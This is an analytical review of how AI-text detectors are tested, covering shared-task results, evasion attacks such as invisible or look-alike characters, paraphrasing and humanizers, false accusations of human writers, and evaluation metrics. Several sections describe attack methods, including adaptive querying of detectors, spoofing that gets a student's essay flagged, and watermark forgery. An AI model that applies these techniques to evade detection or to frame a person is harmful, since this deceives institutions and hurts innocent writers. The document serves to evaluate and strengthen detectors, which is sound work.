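*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month research competition, known as a shared task, that drew 23 detectors from nine teams. The organisers gave the teams *RAID*'s training data, which covered every generator and genre in the test. They also shared the code that had produced the 11 attacks, so teams could make as many altered training texts as they liked. Only the test documents were new, which were 200 human texts in each genre and their machine-written counterparts.

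The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that some of the detectors caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Unaltered text | Average under attack | Worst result on any one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.3 | 97.7 | 91.6 (paraphrase) |
| Leidos, version 1.0.2 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.3 (paraphrase) |
| Leidos, version 1.0.1 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 78.8 (invisible characters) |
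| ALERT, version 1.1 | 91.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 (invisible characters) |
| Binoculars | 79.0 | 71.3 | 37.7 (look-alike characters) |

Pangram and Leidos, a US technology contractor, tied for first place under attack. Binoculars, the organisers' baseline, was not trained on *RAID*. Most of the winners' lead over it was not due to the attacks, since Pangram was 20 points ahead on unaltered text and 26 points ahead under attack.

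Leidos built both versions of its detector from the same small language model and changed only how the detector sorted and weighted its training examples. The two versions performed almost equally on unaltered text. But one caught 92.7% of the texts with invisible characters and the other caught 78.8%, even though the team had the code for that attack.

An attacker who knows which attack works best will use that one, so for the same texts and threshold:

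TPR against an adaptive attacker ≤ lowest TPR on the list ≤ average TPR on the list

For Pangram, the last two terms are 91.6% and 97.7%, and the shared task didn't measure the first. An attacker can also choose a different attack for each text. Pangram missed between 0.7% and 8.4% of the texts under each of the 11 attacks. Suppose someone tried all 11 on every text and submitted any version that passed. If each attack worked on different texts, 27% of the texts would evade detection, which is the sum of the 11 miss rates. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 8.4%. An attacker who can invent new attacks as well as query the detector may do much better, and a benchmark score puts no limit on how much.

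### Why the scores were so high

The most favourable explanation is that detectors can learn to withstand attacks their developers know about. Dugan and colleagues read the results this way, and the pattern across attacks supports their interpretation. Cleaning the text before scoring it largely neutralised the simpler attacks, but paraphrases and synonym swaps remained difficult even for teams that had the code. One team neither trained on *RAID* nor prepared for its attacks, and its two detectors caught only 3% to 4% of the texts with look-alike characters, compared with 91.9% for Pangram.

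Robustness to known attacks is worth having. As Dugan and colleagues point out, most of the text a commercial detector receives probably comes from a few popular models and a few kinds of writing, so it makes sense for a developer to concentrate on those.

But the winners may also have specialised in *RAID*. Pangram's team, for instance, searched the training set for the machine-written texts that its detector got most wrong, and retrained on them. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but it can easily fit the detector to one benchmark. Karr and colleagues later found that Pangram's commercial product missed about 97% of abstracts run through a humanizer. They used a different version and threshold, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but nobody could have predicted this failure from the *RAID* result.

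Dugan and colleagues warn that success in such a constrained setting doesn't imply success on text from unfamiliar models. They also say it is unclear whether the results would hold for a wide range of prompts and paraphrases, and they want future tests to include many humanizers.

Dugan and colleagues raise a narrower worry about overfitting, which means learning quirks of particular data that don't hold elsewhere. The organisers had given teams links to the public collections that supplied *RAID*'s human texts, so a detector might have trained on some of the human documents in the test. It would then give those documents unusually low scores. The organisers could then reach a 5% false-positive rate with a lower threshold, which would catch more machine text. Dugan and colleagues think this unlikely, because the test documents are a tiny fraction of most of those collections.

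A third explanation is that *RAID* contains features that separate its human texts from its machine texts but wouldn't do so elsewhere. All the machine-written recipes had numbered steps, and none of the human ones did. Some human abstracts had line breaks at regular intervals, which the machine-written ones lacked. A detector could score well by looking for numbered steps, but it would then flag anyone who numbers their own recipe.

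To see how much this mattered, Dugan and colleagues removed the worst examples by hand and trained a RoBERTa classifier on *RAID* with and without them. Removing them lowered its score from 92.67 to 89.67, increasing the shortfall from a perfect score by about 40%. Subtler give-aways may have remained in the cleaned data. Dugan and colleagues don't consider the experiment enough evidence to say whether such features explain the winners' results.

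The scores by genre suggest that some entries did rely on them. One team's RoBERTa model caught 3% to 7% of the machine-written texts in five of the eight genres, but 83.1% of the abstracts and 98.8% of the recipes. Dugan and colleagues suggest that these two genres may be easy because they are formulaic. However, Binoculars, which was not trained on *RAID*, caught 76.4% of the recipes and 76.0% of the abstracts, slightly below its average. RADAR's result on recipes fits their explanation better, because it was not trained on *RAID* either and still did better on recipes than on any other genre.

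Give-aways probably don't explain most of the winners' success, since the classifier still scored nearly 90 without the worst give-aways. Specialisation is harder to rule out, because the teams could prepare for every attack in the test.

Features that look useful in training can be useless on other text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a team's account of its entries in another detection contest, describes features tied to particular generators that separated the training texts very well. The detector found none of them in text from outside the training domain. The team dropped all such features from its next detector and kept only those, such as measures of vocabulary, that worked on every kind of text.

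### Training a detector on altered text

Developers usually harden a detector by applying attacks to some machine-written texts, adding the altered texts to the training set, still labelled "machine-written", and retraining it. The detector may learn something general about machine text that survives rewriting, or it may learn to recognise the marks that those particular attacks leave. Testing it on the same attacks can't show which it has learned.

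Leaving an attack out of training can show how well a detector handles attacks it hasn't seen. A developer with five attacks can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each attack has been left out once. If the detector catches 95% of texts altered by familiar attacks but 50% of those altered by the unfamiliar one, the 50% is a better guide to how well it will work against next year's humanizers. The attack left out has to differ in kind from the others, because a detector trained on one paraphrasing model will probably do well against a similar one. Even then the test isn't adaptive, since the tester chooses which attack to leave out without looking for the detector's weak points.

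Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, tested their detectors on new texts but not on new attacks. They altered 1,087 human news texts and 14,131 texts by 13 models in ways ranging from typos to paraphrases. They hardened one detector in the conventional way, by adding altered machine text to its training set. They designed a second detector that cleans each text into a standard form, measures how much the cleaning changed it, and gives a classifier those measurements along with the text.

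The table shows the percentage of altered machine texts that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change to the text | Conventional hardening | Redesigned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Mixture of changes to characters | 59.3 | 91.2 |
| Mixture of changes to words | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Mixture of rewritten sentences | 48.8 | 82.6 |

Without hardening, the same kind of model had caught 94.3% of unaltered machine text. Teja and colleagues conclude that conventional training copes with superficial noise but fails against rewriting that preserves the meaning, where it caught 48.8%. Their figures don't fit this conclusion very well, because look-alike characters, an extremely superficial change, lowered detection even more.

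The redesigned detector did much better on every row, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Teja and colleagues set aside a tenth of the texts for testing, including about 109 by people. At a 1% false-positive rate, only one of these is wrongly flagged, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring human texts. The conventional detector's training set also contained altered machine texts but no altered human ones. If the redesigned detector was trained on the same mixture, its measurements of alteration would have given it another way to identify machine texts, because only machine texts were altered.

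Neither detector faced an attacker who knew the defence. Teja and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the ones they list are standard changes such as typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases, with no sign that anyone fitted them to either detector. An attacker who knew how the redesigned detector worked would look for rewrites that its cleaning step leaves almost unchanged. Teja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest future work on attackers who learn to find such rewrites by querying the detector. The rise from 48.8% to 82.6% is therefore evidence of better protection against a known list of attacks.

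Duan and colleagues let the attacker adapt during training. After each rewrite, the attacker updates its model of the detector and the detector trains on the rewrite, so later rewrites respond to a detector that has learned from earlier ones. They report that older hardened detectors, including RADAR, fell close to chance against a strong rewriting attack when trained on few examples. Against whichever of four attacks worked best, their own detector's failure rate averaged 8.2 percentage points below that of the best earlier detector. But they chose those four attacks in advance and did not test an attacker who adapted to the finished detector.

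### Contests between builders and breakers

A contest can provide adaptive attackers by rewarding one group of people for fooling the detectors that another group builds. PAN, a long-running series of contests on authorship, and ELOQUENT, which tests generative language models, have jointly run such a contest, called "Voight-Kampff", since 2024. PAN's participants, the builders, submit detectors. ELOQUENT's participants, the breakers, receive short summaries of human texts and have a language model write new texts from them. The breakers score a point whenever a detector classifies one of these texts as human.

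In the first year, each detector saw two texts and had to pick the human one. Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024) lists 30 submissions from builders and four from breakers. The builders won easily, so in 2025 the organisers made the task harder by showing detectors one text at a time. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 teams submitted detectors that year. Although 49 participants had registered as breakers, only five teams submitted texts.

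The best detector averaged 0.989 out of 1 on five measures that included AUROC and F1. It missed 1.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. A simple baseline that counts common short sequences in a text scored 0.922, and only about a third of the teams beat it. The breakers had also improved. On their hardest set, the detectors missed 62.5% of the texts on average, though each set had only 22 texts.

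The winner, Dominik Macko's team, had added text with look-alike characters to its training data. It had also chosen among versions of its detector by testing them on 2,000 texts from 18 other collections, which penalised versions that worked only on the contest's data. Of the seven alterations that the organisers applied themselves, only paraphrasing affected this detector, which missed 42% of the paraphrased texts. But the paraphrasing model often produced nonsense or long runs of spaces and punctuation. Few real writers could have submitted such text, so the 42% is weak evidence of how the detector would handle ordinary paraphrases.

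Bevendorff and colleagues found that three of the alterations fooled the ten best detectors more often than the full set of detectors, which they describe as "hinting at overfitting". Another possible reason is that some of the lower-ranked detectors flagged most of the human texts as well, and one flagged all of them. A detector that flags every text has a miss rate of zero, however much the machine texts have been altered.

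PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) set out contest rules that make it harder to prepare for a fixed list of attacks. The machine texts imitate the style of a particular human author, and the organisers said the test would contain surprises, such as new models or unknown alterations. The genres were the same as in training. The second-placed team averaged 0.974 on the same five measures, so at least one detector still worked well on unfamiliar material.

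These contests are only partly adaptive. PAN's builders submit finished software, which they can't change in response to the breakers' texts. The breakers send their texts to the organisers, who run the detectors, and the published procedure gives the breakers no chance to see a score and revise. They can adapt from one year to the next, however. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, found that retraining a detector stopped the attack that had won in 2025, but that new attacks got past the retrained detector. They also found that other detectors often caught the texts it had missed. The retrained detector would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark of the previous year's attacks.

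The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned a 2026 contest with three roles. In its evaluation plan (NIST, 2026), "generators" build systems that write text, "prompters" write instructions for those systems, and "discriminators" build detectors. The detectors must also predict what share of readers would believe each text, because NIST wants to study persuasive falsehoods as well as detection. Teams must finish training and tuning before they submit a detector, and NIST runs it on its own servers with texts that the teams never see.

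NIST defines success for a generator as an AUROC close to 0.5, where the detector does no better than chance. It gives less credit for pushing the AUROC towards 0, since text that consistently looks more human than human writing can be detected for that reason. The plan has two scored phases, so if NIST releases results between them, teams could use what they learned in the first to adapt in the second. The plan forbids participants from advertising their rankings, which would stop a vendor from using a good result on one test to make general claims about its product.

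The plan scheduled the scored phases for July to October. The contest's web page, NIST's *GenAI* (2026), later gave new dates for the trial run, in September and October, but no dates for either scored phase. The page had no results for a buyer to consult.

Breakers in these contests have less access than a humanizer company, which can subscribe to a detector and check every change against its score. A university that wants to know how a detector would fare against such a company has to arrange the test itself. It could have the vendor keep one version of the detector unchanged for a few weeks while a small team tries to beat it. The team would see the detector's scores and have a limit on how much it could damage the text. If the team fails, the result is more informative when the university has recorded how many hours and queries the team used, because failing for one afternoon is weak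 evidence that no attack exists.

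## Testing altered human writing for false accusations

Tests against evasion usually alter machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human writing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, a detector paper from November 2026, still pairs its rewritten AI texts with the same 6,000 unaltered human ones. But honest writers alter their text too. They run it through grammar checkers, copy it between programs that format text differently, or ask an editor or a chatbot to improve it. A detector that gives altered text higher scores, whoever wrote it, will flag these writers. A test that alters only machine text can't reveal this problem, and the higher scores may even be counted as a success.

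### Who alters human writing

Some changes to human writing are accidental. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a detector for Czech and were surprised by how well it did on essays by Czech schoolchildren. The essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but keep two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the share of essays wrongly flagged rose from 28.4% to 57.6%. The detector was too inaccurate for real use, but the test shows that a change invisible to readers can greatly increase false accusations.

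Writers who have a chatbot polish a draft do so deliberately, but they may not regard it as cheating. Someone else may also alter a writer's text, or plant a copy of it, to get the writer accused.

A flag caused by stray formatting is a false accusation. Whether a flag on a polished draft is also false depends on what the rules allow. Someone who has been framed is innocent but may not know why the detector flagged the text. A test should therefore report these three cases separately.

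### Altering both sides

In October 2026, Apu Chandraw Shill and Rabindra Nath Nandi published *Attacking Only Half the Data*, which applies the same changes to human and machine-written texts. They call this two-sided evaluation. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written texts from *RAID*, spread evenly over its eight genres, along with versions of those texts altered by each of its 11 attacks. They scored all of these with nine detectors: Binoculars, Lastde, RADAR, a RoBERTa classifier, Fast-DetectGPT running on three different language models, and two simple detectors that average the log-probability or rank of the tokens, called log-likelihood and log-rank.

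They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the texts in one half of the unaltered human writing, then checked it on the other half. Across the nine detectors, the thresholds flagged 1.1% of the second half. The alterations, not badly chosen thresholds, therefore caused the much higher rates on altered human texts.

For each attack, Shill and Nandi calculated two AUROCs:

- **One-sided:** the chance that an altered machine text scores higher than an unaltered human text.
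- **Two-sided:** the chance that an altered machine text scores higher than a human text altered in the same way.

The log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered text. Adding invisible characters to only the machine texts raised it to a nearly perfect 0.996, but adding them to the human texts as well lowered it to 0.576, not much better than guessing. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts.

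The invisible characters raised the scores of both human and machine texts. Shill and Nandi report increases of 2.3 for human texts and 1.4 for machine texts, on a scale where the average unaltered human text scores 0 and the average unaltered machine text scores 1. The averages therefore rose to 2.3 and 2.4, so an altered machine text scores far above an unaltered human text but almost the same as an altered human text. Scores probably rose because a language model soon assigns a high probability to a character that keeps recurring, which makes the text look more predictable.

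The table gives the percentage of altered human texts that seven of the detectors flagged, at thresholds that flag about 1% of unaltered ones.

| Detector | Invisible characters | Look-alike characters | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Extra spaces | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-rank | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Binoculars | 62 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
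| Lastde | 10 | 71 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RADAR | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Misspellings, extra spaces, British spellings and odd capitals hardly raised any detector's false-positive rate. Invisible and look-alike characters caused most of the increase, and honest writers rarely have many of these in their text. *RAID*'s attack inserts invisible characters so densely that almost no run of three characters from the original survives. Someone who copies a paragraph from a web page might pick up a few invisible characters, but the study doesn't show how many false flags a few would cause. The 98% figure is evidence that the detector responds to something other than authorship, but it isn't an estimate of how many honest writers the detector would flag in practice.

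Paraphrasing is a more realistic concern because honest students also buy humanizers to avoid false flags, as The Star reported. Fast-DetectGPT running on GPT-Neo flagged 20% of human texts after a paraphrasing model had rewritten them, so a humanizer could cause the accusation a student bought it to avoid.

A detector that does better on unaltered text can also falsely accuse more honest writers. Shill and Nandi reran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of larger models, the default in its developers' software. Its AUROC on unaltered *RAID* texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, up from 2%.

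They then repeated the experiment on *DetectRL*, a collection of abstracts, news, stories and reviews, with text from four other models. They used six of *DetectRL*'s alterations and *RAID*'s invisible characters. The log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts that contained invisible characters. When software translated only the machine texts into another language and back, RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956. When it translated the human texts too, the AUROC was 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts. People who draft in one language and use software to translate into another could therefore be falsely accused, although a single translation may not have the same effect.

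Across both collections, the one-sided AUROC was significantly higher than on unaltered text in 31 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack. The two-sided AUROC was significantly higher in none and significantly lower in 93. An AUROC can also rise while the detector catches fewer texts at a fixed threshold, so neither version replaces a count of the altered human texts that the detector flags.

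The study covers only English, both collections date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the nine detectors is a commercial product. Newer generators and detectors would change the numbers. The main result is less likely to change, because it appeared in two collections with mostly different attacks, and altering both the human and the AI-generated text would expose the same problem in any detector that has it.

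### Cleaning the text before scoring it

Text normalisation reverses changes that a reader can't see. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to turn look-alike characters back into ordinary letters, and applied a standard Unicode procedure that converts variant characters to plain ones. In a separate version, they also reduced each run of spaces to a single space.

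This restored 97% of the documents containing invisible characters to their exact original text, and the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate on human texts that had contained them fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Reducing runs of spaces brought detection back to between 90% and 100% of its level on unaltered text, depending on the detector. For look-alike characters in *RAID*, detection recovered to at least 86%.

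Cleaning can't undo synonym swaps, because the replacements are ordinary words and the software has no record of the originals. The swaps make machine text harder to detect, but they don't raise the risk of false accusations.

A larger table of look-alikes made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more unaltered human writing. Shill and Nandi tried the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 pairs that end in a basic letter or symbol. It changed 15% of the unaltered *RAID* documents, compared with 3% for the small table. The list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I can be converted to a small l. On *RAID*, the full list reversed 99.9% of the swapped characters, barely more than the small table's 99.3%. On *DetectRL*, the figures were 98.0% and 61.8%, so a small table works well only if it contains the characters that people use.

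Even the small table turns a Greek alpha into a Latin a, which would spoil the formulas in a physics essay, so the software should clean a copy for scoring and leave the original alone. Testers should clean the unaltered human texts in the same way before setting the threshold, since cleaning can change their scores too. They should also state whether the detector cleans its input, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the detector withstood an attack or the cleaning removed it first.

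The detector in *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) instead points out look-alike characters to the user and treats them as evidence of intent to deceive. A text full of Cyrillic letters in English words deserves an explanation, but the letters don't show who put them there. It is safer to score the cleaned text and report the unusual characters separately, so that they can't raise the score for machine authorship.

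### Short texts

Some detectors flag honest writers because their texts are short. Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words and kept the thresholds they had set on full-length writing. RADAR caught 74% of the shortened machine texts, up from 24% at full length, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of human texts, but the share of machine texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars was stable at every length.

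The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), which analyzes how sentences follow one another, has a similar problem. In two of three settings, it flagged 64% to 71% of human texts under 500 characters, compared with 0.66% in its standard test. A separate threshold for each length would reduce false flags, but RADAR would then catch far fewer short machine texts. Many vendors recommend a minimum length instead. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin suggests at least 300 words, which would exclude many exam answers and forum posts.

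### AI-polished drafts

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how detectors respond to human writing that a language model has polished. They took 300 human texts from six genres and asked five models to polish each one in 11 ways, from "extremely minor" edits to changing 75% of the words. They discarded versions whose similarity to the original fell below 0.85 and ran the remaining versions, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

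GLTR flagged 6.8% of the original texts and 40.9% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Among commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, an older open model, while Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%. Many detectors hardly distinguished light polishing from heavy. A large RoBERTa classifier, for example, flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing.

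These figures probably overstate the risk of a small correction. Saha and Feizi chose each threshold for the highest overall accuracy, which left most detectors with false-positive rates of 1% to 8% before any polishing. Some of the "extremely minor" edits may also have been quite large, especially Llama 2's. Of the 1,200 versions it produced at four levels of polishing, 456 failed the similarity check, compared with 48 of GPT-4o's.

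The effect is smaller but still serious at a fixed 1% false-positive rate. In Shill and Nandi's test on *DetectRL*, the nine detectors flagged 5% to 14% of human texts that a model had polished.

Newer commercial detectors still flag human writing that a model has edited. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model had made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the content. Pangram 4 sorts text into three classes, which the researchers had to reduce to two. At a university, the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI" could decide whether a student is accused, so a test should report how many polished texts fall into each class.

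In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested human writing refined by a model as a separate class, because they consider such refinement generally acceptable. Detectors did worse when they had to distinguish three classes instead of two. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best average F1 fell from 91.3 to 81.1 out of 100.

Rajendhran and colleagues try to detect who came up with the ideas. Their detector uses an outline of the text instead of its wording, and it flagged only 0.5% of the human essays with minor corrections. But when 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines, it flagged 68% of the stories, whereas Pangram 4 flagged 8%. If a university that bans AI-generated text but allows AI brainstorming used this detector, it would accuse people who followed its policy.

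### Non-native writers and professional editing

In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and four colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Liang (2025) recounts in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* that the same detectors were nearly perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 essays by non-native speakers, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The 18 had unusually low perplexity, which suggests that the detectors were penalising writers with a limited range of expression.

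Later results are better but don't remove the concern. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same essays. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of those by non-native writers, compared with 48% for the best of the seven detectors in 2023. Some of the improvement may be specific to these essays, since they have been public for years and a vendor could have trained on them.

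Al Ali and colleagues tested three detectors on Czech texts and found no consistent bias against non-native writers in any of them. Learners of Czech made more grammatical errors, which made their texts less predictable to a language model. Limited vocabulary makes texts more predictable, and seems to matter more in English. A vendor therefore can't use a result in one language to show that its detector is fair in another.

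The two groups of English essays also differed in the writers' ages and topics, so the 2023 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by running 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, before and after professional editors corrected them. Jeong works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing, but the results don't obviously favour it.

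The same editing made false accusations less likely with some detectors and more likely with others. On documents from before ChatGPT, it lowered the share that MAGE wrongly flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Other figures in the paper show changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes. Advising a worried student to have an essay professionally edited could therefore backfire, depending on which detector the university uses.

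The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, but Park and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector without adjusting it to human writing, so the changes after editing are more informative than the absolute rates. The study also didn't include edited machine texts, so it can't show whether editing makes human and machine writing harder to tell apart.

Detectors can also falsely flag native speakers who write formally. Creanga and Dinu (2026) report in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* that a RoBERTa-based detector flagged 76.3% of formal human writing. A test for a university should include formal essays by that university's students, not just casual writing from the web.

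### Getting someone else's text flagged

Researchers use the term "spoofing" for attacks that cause a detector to flag human writing as AI-generated. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe how a teacher could frame a student when the detector searches a store of a model's past outputs. The teacher has the model paraphrase the student's essay, which puts a close copy in the store, and the detector then matches the essay to that copy. This worked every time in their experiment. They note that a detector that tolerates more rewording catches more paraphrased AI text but is also easier to trick into matching an innocent text to something in the store.

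They also considered a group project in which one person contributes a short passage that gets the whole document flagged. To simulate this, they added the most machine-like human passage they had to the start of other human texts, and every detector they tried became less accurate. Scoring each part of a document separately would help, because it would show where the suspicious passage is, though not who wrote it.

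A detector trained on flawed data can be even easier to fool. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) found that 94.7% of the texts by one model in *DetectRL* opened with a stock chatbot phrase. When they put such a phrase in front of 560 human texts, a classifier trained on this data flagged 492 of them. After they removed the phrases from the training data and retrained it, it flagged 16. A teacher who noticed the phrase might well suspect the student too, but a detector shouldn't treat one sentence as proof that a model wrote the rest of the text.

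Watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues collected enough watermarked output to estimate the hidden pattern and could then compose text that the watermark's detector attributed to the model. Some watermarks also encode a customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular person, as *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) warns. The paper also reports that current forgeries leave statistical traces, which an investigator could use to distinguish them from genuine watermarked text.

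None of these experiments shows how often people try to frame each other. Testing for spoofing still makes sense where a flag can lead to punishment, but it requires a different measure of success from evasion testing. A spoofing attack succeeds when changes to a human-written text raise its score from below the detector's threshold to the threshold or above.

### Finding human texts that are really human

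False-positive rates are measured on texts that people wrote, so labelling mistakes can distort them badly. Shill and Nandi found that in one of *DetectRL*'s prepared test sets, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human were machine-written, so a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false-positive rate of 33%. The related training set had the same fault in 10,847 of 32,574 cases. Shill and Nandi avoided the problem by drawing their texts from the original source files.

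A subtler problem with new writing is that some of it contains undeclared AI text. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 recent essays as human examples, but a model wrote 30 of them. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag about 27 of the 30 and 10 of the other 970. The tester will report a false-positive rate of 3.7%, nearly four times the true rate.

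Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on Czech thesis abstracts. It flagged 4% of a sample from 2020 and 2021, and 11% of a sample from 2023 to 2025. Each sample had only about 100 abstracts, so the increase may be due to chance. It could also reflect students' use of AI or more false positives, and the flags alone can't show which explanation is right.

Using a detector to remove suspicious texts from a human test set also removes the human texts that detectors are most likely to misclassify, so a false-positive rate measured on the rest will look too low. Rajendhran and colleagues faced this risk when they set their threshold on web pages that Pangram had labelled human. They therefore also checked their detector on 10,000 web pages collected before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 0.01% of them.

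Testers usually use older text to make sure that people wrote it. Wu and colleagues used only human writing published before 2022. But such texts may have been in a detector's training data, and they are weak evidence of how people write now. According to TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, an analysis of 18,989 abstracts found that words associated with AI became about seven times as common in computational linguistics after late 2022, but barely more common in mathematics. Its author sells a humanizer and has an interest in making detectors look unreliable. The counts also can't show whether models wrote the abstracts or people had picked up the words. If people did pick them up, a detector could pass a test on essays from 2019 and still flag many human-written essays from 2026.

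The surest way to get new texts that are human-written is to have people write them under supervision. Rajendhran and colleagues had their 50 stories written in person for this reason. Pangram 4 still flagged four of them, and they think this was probably because the stories used character names that are typical of AI fiction. But supervised writing is expensive, and 50 texts are too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

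A university could use both archived and new essays. Its archive of essays submitted before ChatGPT's release would provide enough texts to set a threshold. A few hundred new essays written in supervised sessions would show whether that threshold still works for current students. The tester could then apply the same grammar tools, formatting changes and paraphrasing to both sets and count how many more honest writers the detector flags than it did before the changes.

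## How the results are measured and reported

A test against evasion produces thousands of scores, and whether the detector seems to pass can depend on how they are summarized. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the October 2026 study that altered both human and machine texts, found that paraphrasing the machine texts improved Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935. But at a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 68%.

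### Four measures and the questions they answer

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all the texts in the test did the detector label correctly? |
| AUROC | How often does a random machine text score higher than a random human one? |
| Attack success rate | Of the machine texts that the detector caught before the attack, what share does it miss afterwards? |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | What share of machine texts does the detector catch if it may flag only, say, 1% of human texts? |

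Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of human and machine texts. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If evasion cuts its detection rate from 90% to 10%, its accuracy falls only from 98.1% to 90.1%, because it still labels nearly all of the 900 human essays correctly. In a test with 500 essays of each kind, the same change would cut accuracy from 94.5% to 54.5%. The term also has more than one meaning in this field. Dugan and colleagues report "accuracy" at a 5% false-positive rate, but they calculate it on machine texts alone, so it is a true-positive rate.

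AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of human and machine texts, but it covers every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. This is how Binoculars' AUROC could rise after paraphrasing while its detection rate fell. Before paraphrasing, 26% of the machine texts scored below the threshold, some of them lower than most human texts. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more uniform. A text that moves from the bottom of the human range to just below the threshold outscores nearly every human text, which raises the AUROC, but the detector still misses it. Other texts that had been above the threshold fell below it, which lowered the detection rate. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors and lowered the detection rate of all nine.

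The attack success rate isolates the effect of the attack if the tester counts only texts that the detector caught before they were altered. But it is a poor way to choose between detectors, because a detector can have a low rate even if it caught few texts to begin with. In Shill and Nandi's data, synonym swaps cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and RADAR's from 24% to 16%. Binoculars lost about 59% of its detections and RADAR a third, but Binoculars still caught almost twice as many of the altered texts.

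TPR at a fixed FPR is the measure closest to what an institution needs to know, because false accusations limit how it can use a detector. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, argue for this measure using tests of seven detectors on seven kinds of text, including peer reviews, computer code and translations. They chose datasets that the detectors' developers had not used and generated new text with four models. The table gives some of their overall results.

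| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| Log-rank | 0.78 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| RADAR | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 27% |

The AUROCs of Fast-DetectGPT and log-rank are only 0.06 apart, but at a 1% false-positive rate Fast-DetectGPT caught more than five times as many machine texts. On one kind of text, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of machine texts at that rate, and in the worst cases the detection rate was 0%. Tufts and colleagues also found that AUROC tracked the detection rate most closely at false-positive rates of 40% to 60%, which are too high for any school to use. At low false-positive rates the correlation was still about 0.75, so AUROC gives some idea of a detector's usefulness but is too rough for a buyer to rely on.

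The figures for individual tasks are less certain. Each task had 500 human texts, so a 1% threshold depended on the five highest-scoring ones. The human texts were often much longer than the machine ones (human abstracts averaged 2,082 tokens and machine abstracts 428), and Tufts and colleagues expect this made detection easier.

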